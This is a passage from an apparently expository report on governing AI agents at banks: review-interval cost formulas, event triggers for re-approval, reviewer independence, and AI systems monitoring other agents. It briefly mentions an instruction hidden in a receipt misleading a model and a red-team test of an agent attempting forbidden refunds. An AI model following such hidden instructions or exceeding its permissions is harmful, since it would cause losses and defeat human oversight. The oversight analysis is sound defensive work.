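Frequent reviews cost money, while infrequent ones leave defects in place for longer. Let c be the cost of a review, d the number of new defects per month and h the harm that each defect does per month until a reviewer finds it. If reviews happen every T months, they cost c/T per month. A defect that arises at a random time waits T/2 months on average for the next review, so it does hT/2 of harm. With d new defects each month, the total monthly cost is:

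C(T) = c/T + dhT/2

The cost is lowest where the slope of this curve is zero:

−c/T² + dh/2 = 0

T = √(2c/(dh))

Suppose a review of the refund agent takes 40 hours at $150 an hour, so c = $6,000. A new defect arises every five months on average (d = 0.2) and does $7,000 of harm per month. The cheapest interval is √(12,000/1,400), or 2.9 months. If each defect did a tenth as much harm, the interval would be 9.3 months.

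| Interval | Monthly cost of reviews | Monthly harm at h = $7,000 | Total at h = $7,000 | Total at h = $700 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $6,000 | $700 | $6,700 | $6,070 |
| 3 months | $2,000 | $2,100 | $4,100 | $2,210 |
| 6 months | $1,000 | $4,200 | $5,200 | $1,420 |
| 9 months | $667 | $6,300 | $6,967 | $1,297 |
| 12 months | $500 | $8,400 | $8,900 | $1,340 |

A quarterly review is almost exactly right for the first agent, but for the second it costs about 70% more than necessary. Reviewing every agent at the same interval would therefore waste reviewers' time on the safer ones.

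The estimates of d and h don't have to be very accurate. If the true harm is twice the bank's estimate, the interval it chooses will cost only about 6% more than the best one. If the estimate is wrong by a factor of ten, the interval will cost 74% more. The bank can estimate d from its own reviews. For example, if reviewers find seven new defects in 12 agents after three months, d is 7/36, or about 0.2. The harm is harder to estimate, and should include only harm that operators wouldn't have stopped first.

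The formula assumes that reviewers find every defect and that the department fixes it at once. If reviewers find only half the defects each time, a defect waits 1.5T on average instead of 0.5T. The cheapest interval falls to 1.7 months, and the monthly cost rises from about $4,100 to $7,100. The bank could pay up to $18,000 for each review that found every defect before its monthly cost exceeded $7,100. Improving a weak review may therefore be a better use of money than repeating it more often.

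Another assumption is that harm builds up steadily. That might be true of an agent that overpays a few customers each day, but not of one that could lose $300,000 in an afternoon. No practical review interval would prevent that loss, so the bank needs a hard limit on payments.

The formula also treats each agent separately. A fault in a tool shared by 40 agents may do 40 times as much harm. With the same review cost and defect rate, the cheapest interval for checking the tool would be √40 times shorter, or about two weeks. It makes sense to check shared tools and models more often than the agents that use them.

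Finally, the formula assumes that a defect is equally likely to arise on any day. But many defects are introduced by a change, and a reviewer who checks right after the change can find them before they do much harm.

### The case for re-approval after a change

Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, argue that periodic validation assumes a system stays the same between checks. In their hypothetical example, a hedge fund has used a trading model for 18 months. The model retrains every month on new data and relies on a language model from an outside supplier. If the supplier upgrades the language model, the fund's pattern of returns could shift without setting off an alert, because the data feed, the language model and the trading software would each still work.

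Han makes a similar argument about a bank's ability to reconstruct past decisions. In Han's formula, each later change reduces this ability unless the bank kept the earlier version, and more important changes reduce it more. Time matters only because it allows more changes to happen. Han therefore expects failures to cluster around events such as new releases, and argues that banks should renew an agent's authority after these events rather than on a fixed schedule.

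The evidence for this is limited. Agreement with the first Opus version fell only at the third release, but four versions are too few to establish a pattern. Han also didn't compare review schedules. Aldridge and Krawciw report that only 24 of 75 large American money managers that disclosed using AI also disclosed a formal governance policy. This suggests many firms have no formal process for renewing approvals, but it doesn't show that periodic reviews fail where they exist.

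Both papers are most persuasive against reviewing on a fixed schedule alone, which official guidance did not recommend even in 2011. The practical case for letting events trigger reviews is stronger than the evidence in either paper. An agent that gains a tool for bank transfers on 6 August can start losing money that day, and there is no good reason to wait until October to review whether it should have the tool.

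Legal deadlines can also be shorter than a quarter. Aldridge and Krawciw point to Regulation E, a US rule on electronic transfers. When a customer reports an unauthorised or incorrect transfer, the bank typically has ten business days to reach a preliminary decision and 45 days to resolve the matter. On average, a defect arises about 45 days before the next quarterly review. If an agent wrongly rejected a customer's claim soon after receiving it, the 45-day deadline would pass before the next review in about half of cases.

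### Workable triggers

A useful trigger specifies an event, a threshold and a response. Official texts don't set thresholds for agents, so the thresholds in this table are examples for the refund agent under its November approval.

| Event | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| New base model | Any change in the version identifier | Repeat the approval tests before switching, with a full review if over 2% of decisions change |
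| New tool or permission | Any new power to pay, write or delete | Approval before use |
| Higher limits | Possible daily payout above $200,000 | Approval before use |
| New customers or tasks | Any group missing from the tests | Keep the group out until it has been through testing |
| New instructions | Any change in the text | Second line reads the change within five working days |
| Change in a linked agent | A new link, or a failed test upstream | Stop using its output until someone tests the pair |
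| More errors | Over three in the weekly sample of 100, two weeks running | Targeted review within ten working days |
| Different mix of decisions | Share of claims paid moves by ten percentage points | Targeted review within ten working days |
| Incident | Any forbidden action, or a loss over $10,000 | Pause, and review before restarting |
| Weak human oversight | Clerks reject no transfers in a month | Test the clerks' checks within ten working days |
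| Accumulated small changes | Five since the last review, or possible payout up 25% | Full review |

Most of these events need only a short check of what changed. If every new sentence in the instructions triggered a full review, the department would soon stop reporting these changes.

The threshold for small changes should apply to the total change since the agent's last approval, not to the change since the previous week. Three successive 10% increases in a refund limit raise it by 33%, although a team could describe each one as routine maintenance.

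Software can detect some events that might trigger an early review without relying on staff to report them. Narayanan and Nagaraj propose scanning each agent's configuration whenever someone changes it and on a regular schedule. The scan records the base model's version and a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the agent's instructions. Their system also queries the supplier's service for its current version. It can automatically change an agent's status after a new version, a failed upstream agent or a large enough change in the agent's recorded reasoning.

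Thresholds need testing because an agent can cross them by chance alone. The refund agent's true error rate for personal cardholders is 1.5%. In a random sample of 100 decisions, it has a 6.4% chance of making more than three errors even if nothing has changed. Over 13 weekly samples, the chance of at least one false alarm is 58%, and 12 similar agents would produce about ten false alarms a quarter.

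If the bank waits for two bad weeks in a row, the chance of a false alarm for one agent falls to about 5% a quarter. The bank would still notice a large problem quickly. If the error rate rose to 6%, there would be a 73% chance of bad samples in both of the first two weeks. The two-week wait should not apply to incidents such as a forbidden payment, where a single case should be enough to prompt action.

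Poor calibration can be much worse than this. In Narayanan and Nagaraj's simulation, a common way of setting the threshold for changes in reasoning flagged about 90% of the top-tier agents that were behaving normally. Setting the threshold with the same calculation as the live monitor removed the problem. Narayanan and Nagaraj also use a two-stage response, so a single reading above the threshold doesn't lead to an irreversible action.

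An update can also change outcomes for some customers while barely changing the average. Han's refreshed credit model had almost the same overall accuracy as the old one, but it treated 23 applicants differently, all of whom had old scores within 0.0161 of a cutoff. After an update, testers should therefore rerun old cases that were close to a limit, because a small shift is most likely to change the outcome in those cases.

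Tracking the share of each type of decision is also useful. In another of Han's tests, a chain of 50 agents refused 30 of 32 real credit applicants, while a chain of ten refused 19. The longer chain's decisions were more consistent when repeated, so a bank that tracked only consistency could have mistaken its results for an improvement.

### What triggers miss

All three changes to the refund agent would have met a sensible threshold for early review, but nobody told the risk function about any of them. Software would probably have detected the new limit and the new tool, but it might have missed the small businesses if they arrived through an existing queue. Owners also have an incentive to call a change minor when a review would delay their work.

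Some risks grow even if the agent doesn't change. Fraudsters learn which false claims it accepts, the mix of customers shifts, or a clerk who used to read each claim begins to approve everything. Because each week may look much like the one before, a trigger that compares this week with last week will miss these gradual changes. Comparing this week with the original approval will catch them only if they affect something the bank chose to measure. A scheduled review gives someone a reason to look for problems when no trigger has fired, and to check whether the triggers work well.

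The first formula shows the value of combining triggers with a calendar. Suppose material changes occur at a rate of 0.5 a month, and triggers catch 80% of them in time for reviewers to update the file. The rate of missed changes is then 0.1 a month, and the chance that the file is out of date after a quarter drops from 78% to 26%. But if the bank relied on triggers and reviewed the agent only once a year, that chance would reach 70% by the end of the year.

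Good triggers can justify a longer interval. If they catch 80% of defects before they cause harm, d in the cost formula falls from 0.2 to 0.04, and the cheapest interval for the refund agent rises from 2.9 months to 6.5. But the remaining defects may be more harmful than average because nobody noticed them.

A bank shouldn't assume the 80% figure. At each scheduled review, it can count the material changes since the last one and how many of them set off a trigger. When the refund agent was reviewed in October, none of its three material changes had set off a trigger, which would be a poor basis for reviewing it less often.

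The bank could reasonably start by reviewing agents in its own top tier every quarter and those in the middle tier about every nine months, with triggers for earlier reviews in both tiers. For the lowest tier, it could check a sample each year and use software to compare all the approvals with the live settings. It could adjust the intervals as it learns how often defects arise and how many the triggers catch. An agent whose defects could do unusual harm might need a monthly review even if it rarely changes.

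Approvals should also expire, such as four months after the last full review for an agent reviewed quarterly. Otherwise, a busy department can postpone a review indefinitely while the agent keeps running. A short check after a trigger shouldn't extend the approval, because a reviewer who reads only a new instruction hasn't examined the rest of the agent.

### How much reviewers can do

Suppose the bank has 12 agents in its own top tier, and each needs a 40-hour review every quarter. That is 480 hours. If each agent also sets off a trigger every two months, there will be 18 extra checks a quarter. At eight hours each, these add 144 hours, for a total of 624. A reviewer with about 400 hours available after leave, training and meetings can't do all this alone.

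One response is to shorten every review. After the triggered checks, a single reviewer would have 256 hours left, or about 21 per agent. She could instead keep the full 40-hour reviews and do one for each agent every 5.6 months. If the shorter reviews found only half the defects, they would cost about $7,400 per agent per month in staff time and harm, compared with $5,000 for the full reviews. The shorter reviews would be better only if they found at least 70% of the defects.

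A bank can find out which case applies by having a colleague repeat a few of the short reviews in full. Even the four-hour maximum in *Governance Cadence* would leave only 20 minutes for each of 12 agents, which is enough to update a list but not to test a shutdown or redo 59 decisions.

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, describe a related problem with approvals of individual actions. They argue that a fleet of agents produces more requests than people can meaningfully review, and that someone given too much information under time pressure may approve requests without properly checking them. They recommend that software ask for approval only in selected cases and show the person the relevant facts. Their paper has no experiments, but the clerks who approved half of the refund agent's transfers in under six seconds each faced much the same problem.

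Governance reviewers can tire in the same way. A reviewer who opens the same file after three clean reviews will be tempted to check only what changed in the paperwork. Managers can vary the cases and controls that reviewers test each quarter, and occasionally plant a known defect in a test file to see whether they find it. If the number of findings falls, these planted defects help to show whether the agents may be improving or the reviewers have stopped looking.

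The bank can also spread the work out by reviewing four of the 12 agents each month, which would keep every agent on a quarterly cycle without a rush in December. Some results would be two months old when the committee received them, but that seems acceptable in exchange for better reviews. When a new base model affects all 12 agents, one team can run the common tests once and leave reviewers to check how each agent uses the model.

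If the work still exceeds the available time, the bank has to hire reviewers or reduce the number of agents that need this much attention, by retiring some or removing the powers that put them in the top tier. For example, an agent that drafts refunds for a clerk to pay needs less frequent review than one that pays them itself, provided the clerk has time to read the drafts.

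## What makes reviewers independent

Hiring more reviewers helps only if they can spot a defect, are willing to report it and can get somebody to fix it. The Federal Reserve and other US banking agencies call this "effective challenge". In their April 2026 guidance, they apply it to every stage of a model's life and say it takes people with the right expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing and influence to get things changed.

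The agencies left AI agents out of the guidance, so a bank that applies this definition to them does so by choice. The definition fits agents well because it doesn't depend on the statistics inside a conventional model. In the 2011 version, the Federal Reserve and the OCC used the slightly different terms "competence", "incentives" and "influence". "Incentives" is arguably better than "independence" because it draws attention to what a reviewer stands to gain or lose by speaking up.

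### Expertise, independence and standing

The reviewer of the invented refund agent needs to know how card disputes work, how to read an export from the access system, and how an instruction hidden in a receipt could mislead a model. Few people know all of this, so a bank may need two reviewers or a specialist on loan from another department. The FSB describes large financial groups that ran AI "bootcamps" to teach some AI development skills to staff with expertise in their own field. Risk staff would be good candidates for such training. A bank can test a reviewer's expertise by asking her to explain to a committee, with no engineers in the room, how the agent could lose the bank's money.

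A reviewer can ask the engineers questions every day and still be independent enough to judge their work fairly, provided that her career doesn't depend on what she concludes. An engineer on the refund team might know far more about the agent than she does, but he may also be hoping for a promotion if it launches on time.

Standing is easy to overlook because a reviewer can do excellent work without it. A junior analyst might discover that the agent's limit is $500 instead of $200, and the head of cards might thank her and do nothing. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC said that a reviewer's influence comes from explicit authority, stature within the organisation and support from senior management. A bank can write this authority into a policy, but staff will judge senior management's support by what happened to the last reviewer who refused an approval.

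A weakness in any of these areas limits the whole review. If a reviewer recognises 90% of serious defects and reports 90% of those at their true severity, but managers fix only 20% of what she reports, the share of defects that get fixed is:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 ≈ 16%

Training her to recognise every defect would raise this to only 18%, while persuading managers to fix half of what she reports would raise it to about 41%.

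### Kinds of independence and how to protect them

A reviewer can be independent in one respect but not another. For example, she might report to the chief risk officer but see only the files that the card department selects.

| Kind of independence | How she could lose it | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | The head of cards writes her appraisal | A separate line of management with direct access to the board |
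| Pay and budget | Her bonus depends on launching agents on time | Pay based on the quality of her reviews, and a budget the reviewed departments don't control |
| No review of her own work | She helped design the agent's controls | Conflict register, cooling-off period and rotation |
| Access to evidence | The card department chooses what she sees | Her own read-only access to ledgers, logs and settings |
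| Freedom to dissent | Her manager softens a finding before the committee reads it | A right to attach her own opinion, and protection from retaliation |

In its 2015 principles on corporate governance, the Basel Committee says that a bank's board or the board's risk committee should approve the appointment and dismissal of the chief risk officer, and that the bank should disclose a dismissal publicly. This makes it harder for a chief executive to quietly remove a risk officer who objects too often. Direct access to the board is most useful if it includes regular meetings without other executives present, so that asking for one doesn't seem hostile.

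The Financial Stability Forum, the FSB's predecessor, said in 2009 that firms should pay risk-control staff independently of the business areas they oversee. A bank should also avoid paying reviewers by the number of findings, which would encourage them to report trivial ones. If the card department pays for each hour of review, it has a reason to ask for fewer hours, and the risk function has a reason to please the department. A central budget avoids both problems.

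A conflict register lists the agents each reviewer helped to build, the teams she worked in, any shares she holds in suppliers and any job she is seeking in a department she reviews. Someone other than the reviewer should check the register before assigning the work. For people who change jobs, banks can borrow a rule from internal audit, whose standards presume that an auditor's objectivity is impaired if she reviews an activity she was responsible for within the past year.

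Rotating reviewers addresses familiarity, which can develop even between people with no formal conflict of interest. But a new reviewer needs time to understand an agent, so replacing everyone at once would waste what the current reviewers have learned. If three reviewers look after four agents each and each hands over one agent every quarter, nobody keeps an agent for more than a year, and nine of the 12 agents still have a reviewer who knows them.

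Read-only access lets a reviewer examine settings and payments without asking permission or revealing which cases interest her. If the bank buys the agent from a supplier, it has to negotiate this access in the contract, preferably before signing. The reviewer will still need the department to explain some of what she finds, but she should be able to examine the records before asking about them.

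Freedom to dissent means that a reviewer can tell others in the organisation when she disagrees with her own managers. If she rates a finding as high and the head of risk prefers medium, the committee should see both ratings and both sets of reasons. The head of risk can overrule her but can't delete her opinion. She may well be wrong, and the committee can decide that she is.

### The power to suspend an agent

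The strongest form of standing is the power to stop an agent. Suppose that suspending the refund agent costs $15,000 a day in overtime for the clerks who take over. Under its November approval, the most it can pay out in a day is $200,000. Suspending it for a day is worthwhile if the chance of a fault that would cause this loss is greater than:

15,000 ÷ 200,000 = 7.5%

A card department that pays for the overtime when an agent is suspended, but not for the losses if it keeps running, would want much stronger evidence before suspending it. The risk function has the opposite bias, because it doesn't pay for the overtime and would get some of the blame for a loss. A bank can balance the two by letting two senior risk officers suspend an agent immediately, requiring written reasons within a day, and having a committee decide within a week whether the agent restarts. The committee should also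 review suspensions that turned out to be unnecessary. If there are none over several years, the risk officers may be waiting too long.

### How much separation authorities want

Authorities disagree about how far an organisation must separate reviewers from builders. The Federal Reserve and the other US agencies say that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous and effective the review is, "rather than on organizational structure". But they warn of conflicts of interest, such as when reporting lines give developers and validators different incentives, and they recommend deciding who is responsible for each key activity.

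The FSB put more weight on structure in its June 2026 consultation report. It called it essential that risk managers, auditors and testers be separate from developers, and added that they must also have enough power and skill to provide effective challenge. DIGIT's summary of the final version, published in October, mentions clear responsibilities under the same practice but does not mention separation.

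The European Central Bank is more specific about structure in its guide to internal models, which covers the models that large euro-area banks use to calculate their capital requirements. It allows validators to work in a separate unit from the developers and report to a different senior manager, work in a separate unit under the same senior manager, or be separate staff within the same unit. The last two arrangements come with extra conditions, and whether they are suitable depends on a bank's size and complexity.

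| | Applies to | Separation from developers | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve and other US agencies | Conventional models at banks | Enough to keep reviewers objective | Not enforceable |
| FSB consultation report | All AI at financial firms | Functional separation is essential | Voluntary |
| European Central Bank | Models for calculating capital | One of three arrangements | Supervisors' interpretation of binding EU law |

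None of these texts sets a binding rule about who reviews an agent like the one that pays refunds. They also overlap more than their wording suggests. All three authorities would accept a skilled reviewer in a separate risk department, but a separate department would not be enough for any of them if it approved everything without scrutiny.

The US agencies, the European Central Bank and the FSB would probably disagree about whether an engineer in a bank's AI department counts as an independent reviewer of an agent built by a neighbouring team. The US agencies could accept her if her work was rigorous. The European Central Bank's loosest arrangement is similar but would apply only under certain conditions. The FSB's wording seems to rule her out because she belongs to the group that develops agents.

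The choice between the engineer and a reviewer from the risk function depends on how much knowledge the bank loses by going outside the team. Suppose the engineer recognises 90% of serious defects but, out of loyalty to her colleagues, reports only half of those at their true severity. She then accurately reports 45% of all serious defects. If the risk reviewer accurately reports 95% of the defects he recognises, he does better than the engineer when he recognises more than about 47% of serious defects. If he recognises only 40%, the engineer is the better choice despite her loyalty.

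These percentages are invented, and nobody seems to have measured them for agents. But a bank often doesn't have to choose between the engineer and the risk reviewer. The engineer can explain how the agent works and run the tests, while the reviewer selects the tests, watches them and writes the findings. The 2011 US guidance similarly let developers and users do some of the validation work, as long as an independent party critically reviewed it. In that guidance, the Federal Reserve and the OCC also said that separate reporting lines could support independence, but that it should be judged by actions and outcomes. That is still a good compromise between the positions of 2026.

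### What industry and assurance firms told the FSB

The FSB received more than 100 responses to its consultation from banks, trade bodies, technology companies and private individuals. Two of them show how opinions differ on independent review, though they don't represent the rest.

The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026), which represents large financial firms, agrees that lines of defence are a sound way to assign responsibility for AI. However, it wants the FSB to accept that business lines may test and monitor AI for lower-risk uses without the second line. It also opposes separate governance structures for AI where a firm's existing ones are adequate. It thinks governance boards should deal with strategy, accountability and effective challenge instead of approving individual models.

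The exemption for lower-risk uses is practical, because a reviewer who spends a day on an agent that formats meeting notes has one less day for the refund agent. But if the business line alone decides which uses are lower-risk, it can exempt itself from review. The receipt-reading agent described earlier could have received a low risk rating if assessed on its own, even though the refund agent relied on it.

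GFMA itself notes that business users increasingly build their own AI tools with little or no coding. The same person may then build, operate and test a tool. A sensible version of the exemption would let business lines test their own low-risk agents while the second line checks a sample of the risk ratings.

In its *Response to Consultation*, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) asks for more independence in higher-risk uses, with second-line validators separate from both development and operation. They would challenge the agent's risk rating, control design, test plan, thresholds and conditions for use. The review would end in a written conclusion about that particular agent, including its remaining risks and the changes that would require a new assessment.

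AIUC recommends qualified outside assessors where a firm's own staff lack the necessary skill, independence or access to evidence. It promotes its own standard for AI agents, so it would benefit from more demand for assurance, just as GFMA's members would benefit from fewer reviews. They still agree that the effort should match the risk, and AIUC doesn't insist on a particular organisational structure. AIUC says the firm, not the assessor, should decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. An outside assessor who made that decision would have a stake in defending it at the next review.

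### The argument for independence

The case for independent review depends on four claims:

1. People who build or run an agent have reasons to understate its faults.
2. Separating reviewers from those people removes the reasons.
3. A reviewer from outside can still understand the agent.
4. The reviewer's findings change what the organisation does.

The review is worth doing only if all four claims are at least partly true, and each is open to reasonable objection.

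Builders gain from a launch, whether through a bonus, a promotion or the satisfaction of seeing their work in use, while the harm from a hidden fault may come later and fall on somebody else. The objection is that builders also suffer when their agent fails in public and are often the first to worry about it. Engineers sometimes raise a problem that their managers then play down.

A builder can understate a fault without meaning to deceive. Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues tested this kind of bias in an experiment published in 1995. They gave students the same file from a lawsuit over a traffic accident and asked them to predict the judge's award, with a bonus for accuracy. When students knew which side they would represent before reading the file, those on the plaintiff's side predicted about $18,600 more than those on the defendant's side. When they learned their side only after reading,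 the gap was about $6,900.

The students had no history with the case and were paid to be accurate, yet taking a side changed how they read the evidence. A builder who has worked on an agent for a year has much more reason to see a strange result as a fluke. The experiment also suggests that moving a builder into the risk function doesn't immediately make her independent, because she formed her opinion of the agent while she was on its side.

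Separating reviewers from builders does not remove every reason to understate an agent's faults. A second-line reviewer still works for the same company, shares in its profits and may want a job in the business later. She may also be too cautious, because managers may blame her if an agent she approved causes a loss, but few will notice the benefits lost if she rejects a good one. Separation therefore replaces strong reasons to understate faults with weaker and more varied reasons for error. That is still an improvement, especially as the builders will loudly point out any excess of caution, whereas nobody may notice a fault that both sides overlook.

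Perhaps the hardest question is whether outsiders can understand an agent. Builders know which parts of the system are fragile and which test results surprised them, but much of this is never documented. Even the builders lack some information. GFMA points out that most of the large language models financial firms use come from a few suppliers that don't share their training data, testing methods or validation data. It adds that firms may lack the bargaining power to demand more disclosure in their contracts.

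An agent's own account of its reasoning is a poor substitute for records of what it received and did. AIUC would treat the account as unverified and, like Han, prefers the records. It would add records of the permissions the agent used and the approvals people gave.

A reviewer can answer many important questions from these records and from tests, without knowing how the base model works. In one of AIUC's hypothetical examples, an independent tester checks an agent that might issue an unauthorised refund. The tester tries to make it take forbidden actions, read restricted data and decide matters outside its scope. Even someone who knew everything about the base model's training would have to run these tests, because, as AIUC rightly says, assessing the base model alone can't establish whether the bank has configured its agent safely.

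Tests can't rule out a fault that appears only in a rare situation nobody thought to try. If the reviewer can't get enough evidence to justify an agent's powers, she should recommend reducing them. A bank that limits its agent's refunds to $200 needs to understand less about the agent than a bank that sets no limit.

Finally, a finding may change nothing, because managers can accept the risk, extend the deadline every quarter, or fix the document without changing the agent. A bank can check for this by counting how often its reviewers refused or restricted approval, and how many serious findings the department fixed on time. A low refusal rate could mean that builders have learned to submit good agents, but if reviewers have never refused, restricted or delayed anything, it is hard to see what their independence has achieved.

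AIUC asked the FSB to include a detailed case in which a firm restricted, delayed or rejected a use of AI because the evidence or controls were insufficient. Firms like to publicise their successes, so such cases rarely become public unless something goes badly wrong.

### The London Whale

JPMorgan's trading losses in 2012 are among the best-documented failures of a bank's internal review. A JPMorgan management task force published its findings in January 2013, and the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations followed in March with *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*. The system involved was a conventional risk model, but anyone who runs AI agents would recognize how people built, reviewed and approved it.

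The bank's Chief Investment Office invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. Its traders in London also held a portfolio of credit derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. One of the London traders had positions so large that other traders nicknamed him the "London Whale". Between the end of 2011 and the end of March 2012, the portfolio's net size grew from $51 billion to $157 billion. It lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012.

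JPMorgan measured the investment office's risk partly by value at risk, set at the 95% level, which estimates a daily loss that should be exceeded on about one trading day in 20. In January 2012 the portfolio's growing risk pushed the whole bank over its value-at-risk limit. Senior executives, including chief executive Jamie Dimon, temporarily raised the bank's limit from $125 million to $140 million while the investment office waited for approval of a new model that would produce a lower estimate.

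A mathematician in the office's London branch had built the new model. According to the task force, he had never developed a value-at-risk model and didn't get the support he asked for. The bank's Model Review Group, which was separate from the investment office, reviewed and approved his work. The group concentrated on the method and on test results that the investment office supplied, and it required little back-testing (checking a model's past estimates against actual losses).

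The reviewers also decided not to compare the new model's results with the old one's, reasoning that the new model was more sophisticated and would therefore be more accurate. They noticed that staff calculated the figures by copying data between spreadsheets by hand, and described this process as "error prone". But they approved the model at the end of January on the understanding that the investment office would automate the work, which it never did. Immediately after the approval, the office's value at risk halved from $132 million to $66 million.

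At least part of this fall was due to an error in a spreadsheet. To measure how much a rate had changed, the mathematician meant to divide the change by the average of the old and new rates. The spreadsheet divided it by their sum. Suppose a rate rises from 100 to 110:

Intended: (110 − 100) ÷ 105 = 9.5%

Actual: (110 − 100) ÷ 210 = 4.8%

The sum of two numbers is twice their average, so every change came out half as large as it should have. The task force concluded that this probably halved the estimated volatility and lowered the value at risk. A reviewer could have found the error by working through one row with a calculator. Comparing the new model with the old one would at least have shown that the estimate had halved and given reviewers a reason to ask why.

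JPMorgan abandoned the model in May. Using the model it had used before, it restated the investment office's average value at risk for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

The case gives some support to the US agencies' view that rigour matters more than structure. The Model Review Group was outside the investment office but still did a poor review. An expert inside the office who checked the spreadsheets properly would have been more useful.

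The task force's other findings support the case for separation. It found evidence that pressure over the limit breach sped up the review and may have made the reviewers more willing to overlook operational flaws. The investment office's own risk managers played a passive role in the model's approval. At least some of them felt neither independent enough of the business nor able to ask hard questions. The office's risk committee met infrequently, and nobody from outside the office regularly attended.

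A correct value-at-risk model might not have prevented the losses, because managers were already ignoring other warnings. The Senate subcommittee found that a different risk measure had indicated in early 2012 that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year, almost exactly what it went on to lose. A senior risk manager in the investment office dismissed the figures as "garbage". The subcommittee also counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits in the first four months of 2012.

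The task force consisted of JPMorgan's managers, who had reason to present the failure as local, while the senators wanted stricter regulation. The two broadly agree about the model despite these interests, which makes this part of the story more credible. But investigators don't study poor reviews that did no harm, so one case can't show how often weak independence leads to losses.

In their 2026 guidance, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies suggest a better way to handle the kind of pressure JPMorgan's reviewers faced. If a bank urgently needs a model before its validation is complete, they recommend telling the people concerned about its limitations and considering restrictions on its use or closer monitoring. JPMorgan could have run the two models side by side and kept using the old one to enforce limits until somebody had explained the difference. Similarly, a card department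 that urgently needs a new version of its refund agent could use it only for refunds under $50 until the reviewers finish.

### Evidence from many banks

In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli scored the strength and independence of the risk function at more than 70 of the largest listed bank holding companies in the United States. Their Risk Management Index took into account whether a company had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was a senior executive and one of the five best-paid, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. It also covered the experience and activity of the board's risk committee.

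Companies with higher scores before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it, and their profits and share prices held up better. They also had lower "tail risk", the risk of rare but very large losses, measured by a company's average share-price return on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, or about 12 days. Over the longer period from 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year went with lower tail risk in the next.

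This doesn't prove that strong risk functions made the banks safer. A cautious board might both hire a powerful risk officer and avoid risky loans, in which case the board's caution would explain both the officer's pay and the lower risk. Ellul and Yerramilli partly dealt with this by comparing each company with itself over time, which removes the effect of any culture that stays the same, but not the effect of a new chief executive who strengthens the risk function and sells the riskiest businesses in the same year. The bias could also run the other way if banks that plan to take more risk hire stronger risk officers first.

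The index is also a better measure of standing than of independence. A chief risk officer's high pay suggests that colleagues take the role seriously, but it doesn't show whether reviewers further down can see the evidence or disagree with their managers. JPMorgan had a group chief risk officer and a risk committee on its board in 2012, and neither prevented the weakness in its investment office. A bank should therefore look at the independence of the people who review its agents as well as that of its chief risk officer.

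Better evidence about cause and effect comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, India, although it concerns outside auditors, not risk functions. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues described a two-year experiment with 473 factories in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). For a randomly chosen group of factories, auditors were assigned at random and received a fixed fee from a central fund, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. In the second year, these auditors also earned more for accurate reports.

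Under the usual system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to wrongly report that a factory complied with the limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. The experiment therefore supports the claims that incentives distort reviews and that honest findings can change behaviour. It can't show which part of the new system mattered most, because the researchers introduced most of the parts together. The factories also had a regulator to fear, which a card department may not.

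A risk function could copy most of the package at little cost. It already employs its reviewers, so it would mainly need to pay them from a central budget, assign reviews by lot among those without a conflict of interest, and have a colleague repeat a few of their tests without warning. For the refund agent, the colleague might draw ten of the 59 sampled claims and decide them again from the original documents.

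## AI systems as reviewers

A risk function that can't keep up with its reviews might give some of the reading to another AI system. The bank described earlier needed 624 hours a quarter to review 12 high-risk agents in a fleet of 120, or 52 hours for each. If its fleet grew to 10,000 agents and a tenth were still high-risk, the reviews would take 52,000 hours a quarter, enough work for 130 reviewers. A bank that adopted agents to save staff time is unlikely to hire that many people.

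The FSB accepted in its June 2026 consultation report that real-time human monitoring of agents' decisions becomes impractical as their use grows. An agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps and make a mistake at any of them, and the FSB says detecting these mistakes may sometimes require another AI system. In one arrangement, which it calls "AI-in-the-loop", software monitors for problems and people respond to its alerts. Institutions and individuals remain accountable even when machines do most of the monitoring.

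According to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*, the international body for securities regulators reported in May 2026 that some members were experimenting with "AI as a judge", in which AI assesses the performance of other AI systems.

Most of this concerns live monitoring, which is first-line work. A second-line AI reviewer would work more slowly. It would read approvals, risk assessments and logs, and judge whether they are good enough.

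### Deloitte's Risk Agents

Deloitte's *Automating Agentic AI Governance for Banks* describes how such reviewers might work. Deloitte sells consulting and assurance to banks, so it has an interest in its warning that current methods will hold back any organisation that wants thousands of agents. A proposed agent would go through roughly these steps:

1. The owner describes the agent in a structured record called the Specification, which covers its purpose, technology, data, risks and controls, and logs every decision about it. A "Guidance Agent" helps the owner complete it.
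2. Another agent checks whether the law and the bank's policies allow the proposed use.
3. Second-line "Risk Agents", each specialising in one type of risk, rate the risk before controls.
4. "Control Design Agents" propose controls for the agent and for the business process around it.
5. Risk Agents judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They settle most cases and pass exceptional ones to human reviewers in the second line.
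6. The software that releases the agent confirms that it has an approval, sets up the agreed monitoring and access limits, and adds it to the inventory.

The Specification lasts as long as the agent does, and the bank can repeat the assessment whenever it changes. Deloitte would introduce the Specification first, then the Risk Agents, starting with the risk types best suited to structured assessment. Each Risk Agent would need its own Specification and approval. People would still judge very high-risk uses and answer for the Risk Agents' decisions. Independent assurance would also stay manual "for now".

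Deloitte gives no figures for how often Risk Agents reach the right answer or how many cases they escalate. A well-kept Specification would help human reviewers too, but Risk Agents can only be as good as the record they read. In the invented refund example, the agent's limit rose from $200 to $500 in July. This change would have triggered a new assessment only if it had been recorded in the Specification or made through the release software, and the operations manager could have changed a live setting without doing either.

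The Guidance Agent also takes its questions from the Risk Agents. If no Risk Agent needs to know what the clerks see on their approval screen, nobody will ask the owner about it, and the Specification will still look complete.

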